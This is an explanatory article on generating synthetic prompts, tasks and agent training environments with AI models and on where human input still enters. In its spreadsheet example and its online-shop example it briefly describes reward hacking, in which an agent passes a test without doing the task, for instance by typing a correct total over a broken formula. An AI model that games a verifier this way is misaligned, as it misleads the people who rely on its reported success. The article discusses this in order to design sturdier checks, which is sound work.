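# Generating training data and environments with AI models: how much human input is still needed

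## What is generated, and where human information enters

Synthetic data is training data written by a model rather than a person. For developers of large language models, it first meant text, such as questions, answers and worked solutions. It now includes working software too, because many of the models being trained are agents, which answer questions but also take actions such as opening files, running code and searching the web. Agents need environments to practise in, and existing models now build those environments, write the problems set inside them, and write the tests that grade the attempts.

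All of the generated material still depends on people, who asked the original question, wrote the program that the agent has to repair, or decided what counts as a right answer. How much human input the method still needs varies considerably with the type of input.

### Two ways of training on generated tasks

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further with two other methods, both of which use generated tasks.

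Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate demonstrations, each consisting of a task x and a good response y. Training minimises the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the response. For an agent, the response is the whole record of its reasoning and actions. People can write the demonstrations, or a stronger "teacher" model can generate them. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 attempt 112,686 generated office tasks and trained three smaller models on the filtered records. One rose from 879 to 1565 on GDPval-AA, a chess-style rating based on pairwise comparisons of finished professional work. The teacher's rating is 1646. The choice of teacher made a large difference. With the same starting model and the same 30,000 tasks, the model trained on GLM-5.3's records reached 1483, while the one trained on a weaker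 teacher's records reached 1248.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstration. The developer supplies a task and a way to score attempts, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several attempts at the same task. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the weight of attempt i as (rᵢ − μ) / σ, where rᵢ is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts succeed and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each success has a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Whether a task is useful for training a given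 model therefore depends on the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

The choice between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning is partly practical. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training environments, for the research group Epoch AI. They reported that these environments were used mainly for reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning appealed when a good attempt was easy to produce but a reliable grader was hard to build.

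### From one spreadsheet request to a family of tasks

Suppose an office worker sends an AI assistant a workbook and says the regional totals on her summary sheet have been wrong since she added March. The totals are wrong because the sum formulas stop at row 60, while the March sales run to row 92. With her permission, the AI company keeps a record of the session.

The saved request and its workbook are a seed, a piece of human-made or logged material from which a model, called the generator, produces further tasks or data. The generator begins with expansion, which turns each seed into many new prompts, tasks or environments. From this seed it might write a hospital stock list in which some quantities are stored as text and so are left out of the total, then a payroll sheet with one employee entered twice. A harder version of the original could contain two errors that partly cancel, so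 that the total looks plausible.

Each variant needs an environment, which is the software the model acts in during training, including its tools, files and databases and the rules for how they respond. Li and colleagues use a formal definition with a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward, and an observation function that limits what the agent can see. Here the state is the workbook's content, an action is a tool call such as "extend this formula to row 92", Excel's recalculation is the transition, and the agent observes only the cells it asks to read. The generator fills the workbook with invented rows and may add an email explaining which branches belong to the northern region.

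A task is a problem set inside an environment, together with a way to grade the attempt. Barber and Denain note that a single Excel clone might support hundreds of tasks. The verifier is the test, program or judging model that does the grading. Usage varies. Li and colleagues count the reward as part of the environment, while Barber and Denain put the grader with the task. For the spreadsheet, the generator can easily get a verifier by working backwards. It writes a correct workbook, saves a copy as the reference, and then plants the error. The verifier recalculates the agent's edited file and compares the totals with the reference.

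An agent could pass that test by typing the right number over the broken formula. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the verifier without doing the intended task. A second check prevents this particular exploit by changing one March figure, recalculating, and testing whether the total changes. Before training starts, a few models attempt every task, and the developer repairs or discards tasks with missing information or a faulty test.

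Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a real pipeline similar to this one in *Spreadsheet-RL*. Its seeds are posts on ExcelForum, a public help site, each with an attached workbook and a thread of replies. A coding agent reads the thread, makes the edits in Microsoft Excel, and saves the result as the reference workbook. Rules then remove samples that trigger Excel errors or fail an automatic check of their values. The pipeline produced 5,928 tasks from 18,855 threads, whereas the imagined pipeline produces more tasks than it has seeds. Its reference answers are also less certain to be correct than those in the planted-error method, because each one depends on a model having understood and solved the problem.

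Human information enters through the threads, which contain 144,694 replies, many from people explaining how to fix someone else's workbook. Chi and colleagues say that the process needs no human experts, which is true only in the sense that it needs no paid ones.

The training had a modest effect. A small model with four billion parameters went from 12.0% to 23.4% on SpreadsheetBench, a test of 912 tasks that also come from online forums and that 20 experts verified. Better instructions and tools added 7.3 points before any training, and reinforcement learning on the generated tasks added the other 4.1.

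### Six human inputs

Information from people can enter such a pipeline in six places.

1. The seed. The worker's request shows the generator what people ask for, in their own words and with their own untidy files. Seeds need not be requests, though. Zeng and colleagues start from lists of occupations, from written descriptions of skills, and from finished professional documents, for which a model infers the assignment that might have produced them.

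2. The human text the generator was trained on. A generator can invent a believable payroll sheet because its pretraining text described thousands of them. This is the largest input by volume and an easy one to overlook: *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that helps to build its own training tasks, but only after pretraining on 45 trillion tokens.

3. Real artefacts, such as code repositories, documents and tool interfaces. People made these for their own purposes, and the way Excel recalculates a sheet carries decades of their decisions. Artefacts can stay real when the prompts do not. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, lists 90,000 coding tasks with real prompts, and another 30,000 coding and 150,000 search tasks with synthesized ones. All of them run in real environments.

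4. The verifier's standard of success. Somebody decided that the totals must match the reference and that a typed-in constant does not count. For a spreadsheet, a few lines of code can express that decision. A market analysis needs a written rubric or a judging model, and either one imports human opinions about what a good analysis looks like.

5. The selection of what to keep or repair. In *WorkFactory* a separate model tries each new task and reports whatever makes it impossible to finish; in one example a supplier's quotation lacked a freight charge of 15 cents per carton, and another model added it. Models do this work, but to rules that people set about what counts as a defect. It has a measurable effect. With 5,000 tasks per condition, planning the information in each task more finely raised the trained model's rating from 1245 to 1293, and repair raised it to 1326.

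6. Outcomes observed in the world. These arrive after a model has acted for a real person: the worker keeps the repaired workbook, or undoes the change. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of its model, turns them into reward signals, and produces a new version every five hours.

The same material can serve in more than one place. The pipeline takes a problem from an ExcelForum thread, which makes the thread a seed, and the coding agent takes the solution from the replies, which helps set the standard of success.

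Several recent systems are described, in one form or another, as needing "no human seeds", but this removes only the first of these inputs. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model to invent small programming puzzles and then solve them, still relies on four of the other five. The only example supplied is a function that returns its input unchanged, and according to the paper the model could start without even that. But the model was already pretrained on human code, and the Python interpreter, also made by humans, works out the correct answers. The researchers defined success as matching those answers, and they wrote the rules for which puzzles to keep, excluding, for instance, those with random outputs or libraries that could damage the system.

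Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, train an agent to plant bugs in real code repositories and then repair them, without human bug reports or test commands. They argue that without real repositories, self-play, in which a model sets its own tasks and solves them, cannot acquire knowledge beyond "the fixed environment rules and the model's existing knowledge". A person who practised only with a Python interpreter would master Python but learn nothing about what real codebases contain. This seems right about knowledge, but self-play can still improve skill. After training on nothing but its own code puzzles, one of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested raised its average score on mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1, so practice can apparently draw out abilities that pretraining left unused.

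### Why developers automate the work

In reinforcement learning, a task stops being useful once the model always solves it, and Barber and Denain heard that developers might retire one at a pass rate of around 70%. A fixed dataset therefore runs out of useful tasks as the model improves, whereas a generator can keep producing harder ones. Building tasks by hand is slow and expensive, at hundreds of dollars or more per task. *Agent World Model* (2026), which describes a pipeline that generated 1,000 database-backed environments, starts from the scarcity of varied environments and the cost of adding more. Barber and Denain's interviewees also found experts hard to supervise, though fairly easy to recruit, and one researcher wondered how to make sure that contractors were not simply using language models themselves.

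In the *WorkFactory* experiments, generating more tasks brought diminishing gains. The first 5,000 tasks brought 447 of the 686 points that one model gained, and the step from 75,000 to 110,000 brought 13. A developer who can generate almost unlimited tasks still has to decide where human effort is worth paying for, which means working out which of the six inputs can be reduced, by how much, and for which tasks. The inputs are not independent. A generator with fewer seeds relies more on its pretraining, and one without real artefacts has to invent the files and tools as well as the problem. The kind of task also matters. A program can check a regional total in seconds, but only the owner's later use of the repaired workbook can show whether it still suits her after six months.

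## Choosing seeds and expanding them into many prompts

A developer building such a pipeline first has to choose the seeds. Expansion can turn one seed into hundreds of prompts, but those prompts tend to keep the seed's subject, difficulty and wording, so anything the seeds leave out is usually missing from the training data too. Developers use six main kinds of seed.

| Seed | What it supplies | What it lacks |
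|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | Clear tasks that someone chose on purpose | Quantity, and whatever the writers did not think of |
| Logged user requests | Real wording, real files, and how often people ask for each thing | Enough hard tasks, and anyone who does not use the product yet |
| Web documents | Facts and subject matter in enormous quantity | A user who wants something |
| Code snippets | Material that a computer can run and test | The reason a programmer needed help |
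| Lists of topics or personas | Control over what the data covers | Content, which the generator has to invent |
| No explicit seed | Very cheap prompts in any number | Human information beyond what the model already absorbed |

### What the sources are like in practice

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) points out that people who write tasks tend to write popular ones. Logged requests avoid this bias because nobody writes them for a dataset, but they have their own. *WizardLM* (2023) reports that the conversations on ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT sessions, lean towards easy and moderate requests. DeepSeek uses its own employees' logged sessions as seeds.

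Logs need a lot of cleaning. In *From Real to Synthetic*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) started with 1.92 million conversations from seven public datasets and dropped the incomplete and non-English ones. To remove near-repeats, they grouped similar requests using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and kept one request from each group. That left 690,000, which a judging model scored on seven criteria, including specificity and technical accuracy. Only the 29,000 with full marks, 1.5% of the original number, became seeds.

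Those 29,000 are good examples of demanding requests, but they no longer represent what people usually ask, because the first step removed the common requests and the second removed the easy ones. Zhu and colleagues also describe all seven datasets as human-labelled, but one of them, UltraChat, is model-generated, so some of the supposedly human seeds may have been written by a model. Anyone who reuses a public seed set should check it for model-generated prompts.

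Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, selected seed prompts for rarity as well as difficulty. They used a model to tag about seven million existing prompts with the skills and knowledge each one requires. They then kept prompts with a tag that appeared fewer than 200 times, prompts with more than four tags, and prompts that a base model predicted unusually badly, which left about 1.2 million. When they trained a model on sets of 20,000 prompts that differed in coverage and difficulty, scores rose with both, and coverage seemed to matter more at that size. This is a reason to look for unusual seeds before making existing ones harder.

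A web document has plenty of content but no request, while a log has the opposite weakness. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, treated the document as the answer and had a model write the instruction that might have produced it. Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, uses a web page either as the response or as raw material that the user wants rewritten. Code can also serve as a seed. *Seed-Coder* (2025), on a family of coding models from ByteDance, describes taking seeds from GitHub files, and also from notebooks and forum discussions, which include explanations and complaints that a bare snippet lacks.

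One way to seek broad coverage is to generate prompts from a list of topics. The pipeline in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) removes duplicate topics, then prompts a model for new instructions on each remaining one. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, object that nobody can list every topic at every level of detail, except in a narrow field such as mathematics. They also argue that when prompts are generated from examples, most of the variety in the output comes from those seeds, so a small seed set limits how varied the output can be.

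### Self-Instruct: 175 tasks become 52,445

Most expansion methods descend from Self-Instruct. In 2022, Wang and colleagues, with their labmates, wrote an initial pool of 175 tasks, each with one instruction and one worked example. The generator was GPT-3, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. The pipeline then repeated four steps.

1. It drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two generated in earlier rounds, and showed them to GPT-3 as examples to continue.
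2. GPT-3 labelled each new instruction as a classification task or something else.
3. GPT-3 wrote an input and an answer. For classification tasks it chose the answer first, because otherwise one label dominated. For a task about spotting grammatical errors, for instance, it usually wrote sentences that had none.
4. A filter removed repeats and obvious failures, and the survivors joined the pool.

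The filter compared instructions with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, relative to their lengths. A new instruction entered the pool only if its score against every existing one was below 0.7. "Write a short poem about autumn" and "Write a short poem about winter" share five of six words and score 0.83, so the second would be rejected. "Compose a brief verse about autumn" asks for the same thing as the first but would pass, because it shares only three words with it and scores 0.5. Later pipelines added embeddings because a filter on wording misses repeated ideas that are phrased differently.

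The loop produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 for each seed, with 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable, and everything was right in only 54% of cases.

Even so, fine-tuning on this data raised GPT-3's score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 scored by an early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on user data and human annotations. Much of the gain probably came from learning to respond at all, since the original GPT-3 mostly wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should. Noisy examples can teach a model to respond, but a current model already follows instructions and would gain less from data in which four in ten answers are wrong.

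### Evol-Instruct: harder prompts and rarer ones

Evol-Instruct, the method behind *WizardLM*, rewrote existing prompts to control their difficulty, which Self-Instruct could not do. It started with the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a Stanford dataset that an OpenAI model had generated from 175 hand-written seeds. In each round, the pipeline picked one of six operations at random for each prompt.

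Five of the six operations deepen a prompt by adding a constraint, asking for more depth, replacing general terms with specific ones, requiring more reasoning steps, or complicating the input, for example with a table or a piece of code. Most of these rewrites could add only 10 to 20 words each, because a set of only extremely complex prompts would have harmed the trained model's ability to generalise. The sixth operation broadens the set by writing a new prompt in the same field on a rarer subject. For example, deepening could add a rule to the request about regional totals that refunds must not count, while broadening might turn the request into a question about reconciling a museum's loan register.

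A filter then rejected rewrites that added nothing, got only a short apology or an empty answer from the answering model, or copied phrases such as "rewritten prompt" from the generator's instructions. Failed prompts went back into the pool for another try. Four rounds gave about 250,000 prompts. The 52,000 originals plus four full rounds of rewrites would make 260,000, so roughly 95% of the rewrites must have passed, which means the filter was not strict.

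*WizardLM* claims that these prompts are better than human ones. Its evidence is a comparison of two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained on 70,000 examples from Evol-Instruct and the other on 70,000 from ShareGPT. Human judges preferred the Evol-Instruct model by 12.4 percentage points on a test the *WizardLM* team built to include more hard prompts, but by only 3.8 points on an existing 80-question test. The method clearly helped with difficult requests but had only a small advantage on ordinary ones.

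Experts had to write a separate list of operations for each field because, for example, a demand for lower memory use makes a coding task harder but means nothing in a chat. Later researchers tried to remove this need. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a replacement in which the model reads a prompt, lists ways to make it more complex, plans a rewrite, carries it out and reviews the result. Deepening itself is still in use, and Du and colleagues applied it in 2025 to the rare and difficult seeds they had selected.

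### Persona prompting

A model that receives the same request a thousand times gives much the same output each time, so a developer needs a thousand different requests. Ge and colleagues vary the request by adding a persona, a one- or two-sentence description of a person. When asked for a mathematics problem, the model writes about fuel for three deliveries if the persona is a removals driver, and about reaction rates if it is a chemist.

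Ge and colleagues collect personas by showing a model a web page and asking who would be likely to read, write or like it. For example, a clinical guideline on injections for children yields a pediatric nurse. Some people, such as children and beggars, leave few traces on the web, so the researchers then ask the model who has a close relationship with an existing persona, and repeat this six times. After removing descriptions that were more than 90% similar in wording or embedding, they had 1,015,863,523 personas.

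Even a billion personas do not guarantee varied prompts. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared two sets of persona-generated prompts with two sets written by people. The generated sets were less varied on all five measures, which covered repeated phrases, repeated grammatical patterns and similarity of meaning.

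They also tested whether detail in the persona helps. Two models answered 100 creative-writing prompts in the role of 100 personas, first with the full description and then with only its opening, such as "a PR manager". The short version gave answers that were about as varied. For Llama-3.3-70B, a plain word limit did more than either. It cut the compression ratio, which rises when text repeats itself, from 2.77 to 2.57, while a detailed persona without a word limit cut it only to 2.71. These measures mostly track wording, so they might miss variety that a persona adds to the content. Still, before using long, detailed personas, it makes sense to check whether a job title works as well.

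More recent persona methods rely less on details the generator makes up. *Synthia* (2025) builds personas from real social media posts, and *DeepPersona* uses a list of personal attributes taken from thousands of real conversations with ChatGPT. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 11,000 studies of human subjects to determine which attributes matter for a task and how common each value should be. *Persona Generators* (2026) aims to cover the whole range of possible opinions instead of representing the average user. Such personas are useful for stress-testing a product but would misrepresent its customers.

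### Magpie: sampling from an empty template

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used no seed prompts. A chat model receives every conversation in a fixed template, with special markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model had learned from many conversations that a request follows this marker, so it wrote one. They stopped sampling when the model produced the end marker, then gave the request back to the same model to answer.

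Generating requests this way takes very little compute. For one of the two datasets, generating three million requests took 1.55 hours on a server with four GPUs, and generating the answers took another 50 hours. A system prompt, which describes what kind of assistant the model is, can steer the requests towards mathematics or into Chinese. The two datasets contained four million requests in total, and more than half of those in the larger model's set were for information.

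In Magpie, the human information comes from the model's own training. Meta trained Llama-3-Instruct on more than ten million examples that it never published, and Magpie recovers something like their distribution. Xu and colleagues suggest that models memorise this distribution implicitly. A developer who samples from another company's model therefore gets prompts that resemble that company's training data, which may not resemble the prompts the developer's own users write.

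Du and colleagues later listed scores for one base model, Llama-3-8B, after training on several of these datasets. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judging model compares answers with those of GPT-4, Self-Instruct data gave 7.2, Evol-Instruct 8.5, ShareGPT 9.7, WildChat's logged conversations 14.6, and Magpie 22.7. The datasets range from 100,000 to 652,000 examples and different models wrote the answers, so these scores don't show that Magpie's prompts are better than those of real users. Magpie's answers came from Llama-3-Instruct, whose small version scores 22.9 on the same test, so the trained model may mostly have learned to answer as that model does. ShareGPT's slight lead over Evol-Instruct does undercut the claim that evolved prompts beat logged ones.

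### Real requests filled from documents

Newer pipelines usually take the subject of a request from a document and its form from people, rather than having a generator make up both.

Zhu and colleagues did this with their 29,000 seeds. For each seed, they searched the web for a related page, and a model described who might have read the page and why that person would send the request. They used these as worked examples when they gave a model new pages and had it generate a user, a motive and then the user's request. From an abstract about genetic tests for thyroid samples, the model generated a medical researcher who wants to design a diagnostic tool. After filtering, the resulting set, SynthQuestions, held one million prompts. Llama-3-8B scored 15.4 on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, when trained on SynthQuestions and 3.0 when trained on GenQA, a fully synthetic set ten times as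 large. Meta's own instruction-tuned version scored 20.6.

*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) takes far more from users, starting with about 21.5 million queries from 20 sources. The largest sources are the StackExchange forums (10.6 million), Reddit questions (7.5 million) and GooAQ, a set of search-engine questions (3 million). Logged chats from WildChat and LMSYS add about 1.2 million. Removing harmful queries and any that overlapped with common tests left about 18 million.

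A small model turned each query into a template by replacing its specific parts with labelled blanks. One template is "what effects does ___ have?", with the blank labelled "a medical or psychological condition". For every template, the model also described the sort of document that could fill the blanks and answer the question. The pipeline made one embedding of each whole document and five of different parts of it, then compared these with embeddings of the descriptions to draw six suitable templates for each document. A second small model filled in the blanks and picked out the answer, at least 80% of which had to be copied from the document. A judging model then scored each question-answer pair from 1 to 5 and kept those with 4 or more.

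One example starts from an old mailing-list argument about how often a diabetic should floss. The pipeline matched it to the template above, wrote the question "what effects does diabetes have?", and used the passage on gum disease and dry mouth as the answer. People supplied both the knowledge and the form of the question, and the models only combined them.

Patel and colleagues trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on the resulting pairs and compared them with models trained on the same number of tokens derived from the same documents by other means. The results below are for training runs of about 300 billion tokens.

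| Training text | MixEval (%) | MixEval-Hard (%) | MT-Bench-101 (out of 10) | How often the judge preferred FineInstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 24.0 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| Documents rephrased by a model | 22.8 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| Model-written questions and answers | 27.1 | 18.9 | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| Nemotron-CC, a mixture of such methods | 24.5 | 16.7 | 3.6 | 65.9% |
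| FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 | 3.9 | – |

The comparison with the original documents somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because all these tests consist of questions and only one of the two models was trained to answer questions. The third row is more informative. MixEval accuracy was 27.1% with model-written questions and 33.0% with templates from real users. But the two pipelines also differ in how they select answers and filter the results, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the users' templates. A cleaner test would replace the users' templates with model-written ones and keep everything else the same.

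### Diminishing returns in templates

On the Nemotron documents, FineInstructions produced about 1.08 billion instructions but used only 4.3 million of its 18 million templates. Patel and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of different templates, y, that x documents bring into use:

y = 16,891 × x^0.24

With an exponent of 0.24, variety grows slowly. Ten times as many documents yield 10^0.24, or about 1.7, times as many templates. Doubling the number of templates takes 2^(1/0.24), or about 18, times as many documents. If the exponent stayed the same, going from 4.3 million templates to all 18 million would take about 390 times as many documents.

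The formula is only a rough guide. At about three instructions per document, 1.08 billion instructions would come from roughly 360 million documents. For that many documents, the formula predicts 1.9 million templates, less than half the reported number. Returns clearly diminish, but perhaps more slowly at full scale than the exponent suggests.

Adding documents mostly brings new facts into familiar kinds of request. The mix of templates also changes between the original queries and the finished instructions. StackExchange supplied about half of the queries but accounts for no more than 1% of the instructions, while GooAQ supplied about a seventh of the queries and accounts for half of the instructions. This is probably because short search questions fit almost any document, while long forum questions fit very few. Patel and colleagues say that complex templates are hard to match and fill.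 The finished dataset is dominated by search queries, although the list of sources suggests it would be full of detailed technical problems. A developer should therefore count the seeds that survive to the end of the pipeline as well as those that enter it.

### How researchers measure diversity

The simplest measure is the duplicate rate, the share of prompts that have a near-copy elsewhere in the set. The rate depends on what counts as a near-copy. Zhu and colleagues set the limit at an embedding similarity of 0.85. Ge and colleagues set it at 0.9 and note that a developer who needs only a million prompts could set it as low as 0.5.

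Embedding distance avoids a fixed limit. Xu and colleagues computed the distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour and used it to remove repeats. Averaging the distance over all pairs describes the whole set but can hide tight clusters.

The Vendi score estimates how many different kinds of item a set contains. It uses a table K of the similarities between all n prompts, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. Four unrelated prompts score 4, four identical ones score 1, and two pairs of duplicates score 2. SynthQuestions had the highest Vendi score among the synthetic datasets that Zhu and colleagues compared.

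These measures can rank the same datasets differently. *Self-Foveate* (Li, Lu and Zhao, 2025) compared questions a model generated from Wikipedia passages with questions crowdworkers had written for two well-known tests. The generated questions were slightly more diverse in meaning, as measured by embedding distance (0.851 against 0.840 on one test, 0.835 against 0.786 on the other), but less diverse in wording (0.665 against 0.695, and 0.607 against 0.634).

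A high score on any of these measures doesn't show that the prompts match real requests, because the calculations don't use any real requests. Suppose that 70% of an assistant's users want a broken formula repaired, and 10% each want a chart, a forecast and a mail merge. If requests of one kind are identical and different kinds are unrelated, the real log has a Vendi score of about 2.6. A synthetic set with 25% of each kind scores higher, at 4, although the share of formula repairs is only about a third of that in the real log.

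Du and colleagues' own figures show the same effect. They projected each dataset's prompts onto a 200 × 200 grid and measured how evenly they were spread, which they call spatial entropy. Real conversations from LMSYS scored 4.65, Magpie 4.98 and their own synthetic set 5.02. Real users' prompts cluster in some parts of the grid and are sparse in others, so a faithful copy of them should score lower than a deliberately even set.

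To test whether generated prompts match real requests, a developer has to hold back some real requests and measure how close each one is to the nearest generated prompt. The developer also needs to look for large groups of generated prompts with no real request nearby, and check that different kinds of request appear in similar proportions in both sets. Diversity scores remain useful for their original purpose of catching a generator that keeps producing the same thing.

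### Generated requests are too tidy

A diversity score can easily miss differences in wording between generated and real prompts. *Seed-Coder* notes that generated instructions are usually well structured and complete, while real ones are more casual and more varied. The people who built the pipeline observed this but give no measurement. It fits how these prompts are written, though, because a generator typically has the whole task available before it writes the request, while the office worker knows only that her totals look wrong and may well send the workbook with just "totals off since march??"

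To fix this, the ByteDance team borrowed the style of human prompts. They collected instructions from public datasets to use as styles, and made more by blending random pairs. The generator then rewrote each new prompt in a randomly chosen style. The team also added coding requests from WildChat to the training data, which seems a sensible precaution because a blend of two human styles may be one that nobody uses.

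Imitating the style of real requests is also easier than imitating what they leave out. A prompt rewritten without capitals or punctuation can still contain every fact the model needs. Real requests often omit something important, and the right response may be to look in the file or ask a question. To teach this, a pipeline has to remove information as well as polish, and its verifier has to accept a clarifying question as a good answer.

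### Choosing seeds by purpose

A workable rule is to choose seeds that already have the property the finished data needs most, because that property is hard to add during expansion.

If the model should do well on what people actually ask, the developer should use logged requests as seeds, in their original wording. The developer should record how often each kind of request occurs before removing duplicates, and use those frequencies to decide how many prompts to generate from each. If the model lacks knowledge of a field, documents or code are better seeds, with the form of the questions taken from users, as in *FineInstructions*. For difficult tasks, a few hard prompts from experts, or the hardest ones in a log, can be made harder over several rounds, provided there is a reliable way to check the answers. Topic lists and personas suit a search for weaknesses, where an even spread matters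 more than realism. For a new product with no users, prompts sampled from an existing chat model can be used until real ones arrive.

Most projects will need a mixture of seed sources. For the spreadsheet assistant, the logged sessions would set the proportions and wording of the prompts, and public forum threads would supply more broken workbooks than the company's own users send. A specialist might add thirty or forty rare but expensive errors, such as a currency conversion applied twice, for the generator to vary.

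## Building environments with models

A generated prompt can be useful even when its answer is wrong, as was the case for much of the Self-Instruct data. An environment leaves less room for error because its instruction, starting state, tools, reference solution and tests all have to agree, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the task.

A task in an invented online shop might be to cancel Ms Hartley's March order and refund only the delivery fee. The database must contain exactly one March order in her name, with a delivery fee. The tools must allow cancellations and partial refunds. The reference solution must use those tools to do both, and the tests must accept a refund of the fee but reject a refund of the full price. A generator that got each of the five parts (task, database, tools, solution and tests) right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a consistent task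 only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Some mismatches do more harm than others. If the shop has no tool for partial refunds, every attempt fails and training only wastes some computing time. But if the tests check only that the order was cancelled, an attempt that skips the refund gets full marks, and training makes the model more likely to skip refunds.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* treats a task as a triplet (problem, environment, verification system). A task is correct if none of the three has a critical flaw, and it must also be hard enough to be worth training on. In the shop example, the instruction is the problem, the database and tools are the environment, and the reference solution and tests belong to the verification system. Pipelines differ mainly in which part they start with and how they make the others fit it.

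### Simulated tools

The quickest way to create an environment is to have a model simulate it. The model reads a tool's description and the agent's call, then makes up a plausible reply. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) built a large collection this way. They started from 100 fields, such as healthcare and finance, and had a model divide each into subfields, then tasks, then tools. For example, financial trading led to options trading, then to calculating implied volatility, and finally to a Black–Scholes calculator, which prices stock options. They removed tools that the simulator handled unreliably, which left 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments.

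The simulator also receives notes on the current state, such as which seats on a flight are still free, to keep its replies consistent. Castellani and colleagues checked 698 replies and found 97% correct. They also tested the simulator on 161 calls to tools from an existing benchmark, and 151 replies matched the exact answers given by the benchmark's programs. If each call had an independent 6% chance of a wrong reply, a run of 20 calls would be error-free only 29% of the time. Ordinary runs may well have fewer errors, because the test calls included deliberately invalid ones and most of the mismatches came from harmless differences in the order of checks.

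Castellani and colleagues argue that simulation allows richer tools than programs do, since programmed environments mostly create, read, update and delete records. Their example, Black–Scholes pricing, doesn't support this very well, because a few lines of code can compute the price exactly, while a simulating model has to produce the number itself. Simulation makes more sense for tools that are hard to program, such as one that rates the tone of a customer's letter.

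### Agent World Model: 100 site names become 1,000 environments

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026) describes Agent World Model, a pipeline that writes each environment as a program with its own database. It uses GPT-5 as the generator throughout and follows the order of an ordinary software project, starting with what users need.

1. Scenarios. The seeds are the names of 100 popular websites. GPT-5 extends the list in the manner of Self-Instruct. A classifier rejects sites that people mainly read, such as news sites, and a filter removes near-copies. Limits on each category keep online shops from taking over. The thousand results include real services, such as Jira and Gmail, and invented ones, such as ClinicPaws Veterinary Practice Suite.
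2. Tasks. GPT-5 writes ten tasks for each scenario, with concrete names and numbers. An agent must be able to complete them through tool calls alone, without clicking on anything, and the user has already logged in.
3. Database. GPT-5 works out which tables the ten tasks require and writes the commands that create them. A task about cancelling an order, for instance, implies an orders table with a status column. The pipeline runs the commands in SQLite, a small database program.
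4. Starting data. GPT-5 lists what each task presupposes and writes matching records, about 129 per environment. The pipeline then inserts them into the tables.
5. Tool design. GPT-5 specifies the smallest set of tools that makes all ten tasks possible, with the inputs and outputs of each. In pilot runs without this plan, environments with more than 30 tools often had inconsistent interfaces.
6. Program. GPT-5 writes the code for the tools, on average about 2,000 lines for 35 tools. They follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. The pipeline starts the program and checks that it responds and can list its tools.
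7. Verifier. For each task, GPT-5 writes a function that compares the database before and after an attempt, and describes what success and failure look like. During training, a judging model reads the comparison together with the record of the attempt.

When a component fails to run, a separate model call condenses the error message into a diagnosis. GPT-5 then tries again with the diagnosis in its instructions, up to five times. The pipeline accepts a database if fewer than 10% of its tables or records cause errors. If the retries run out, it keeps the best version. More than 85% of components worked at the first attempt. The process cost about $57 per 100 samples, so an environment with ten tasks probably cost less than a dollar.

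The pipeline checks that the program starts, but it never writes a reference solution, so it doesn't establish that the tasks can be completed. Wang and colleagues had two models inspect 100 environments. The first found bugs in 74% of them and the second in 83%. Most bugs affected only unusual inputs or a few tools, but the first model classified 14.0% of tasks as impossible to complete, and the second 11.5%.

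Wang and colleagues report that the three models they later trained each failed every attempt at 24% to 28% of the tasks. They take this as evidence that the tasks are challenging, but if about one task in eight is impossible, nearly half of the unsolved tasks could be broken.

### Building the environment before the tasks

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with tasks from two existing collections. A model infers what kind of environment each task requires, plans the rules, state and tools, and writes them as a Python program. It then invents the starting data and writes new tasks to suit that data.

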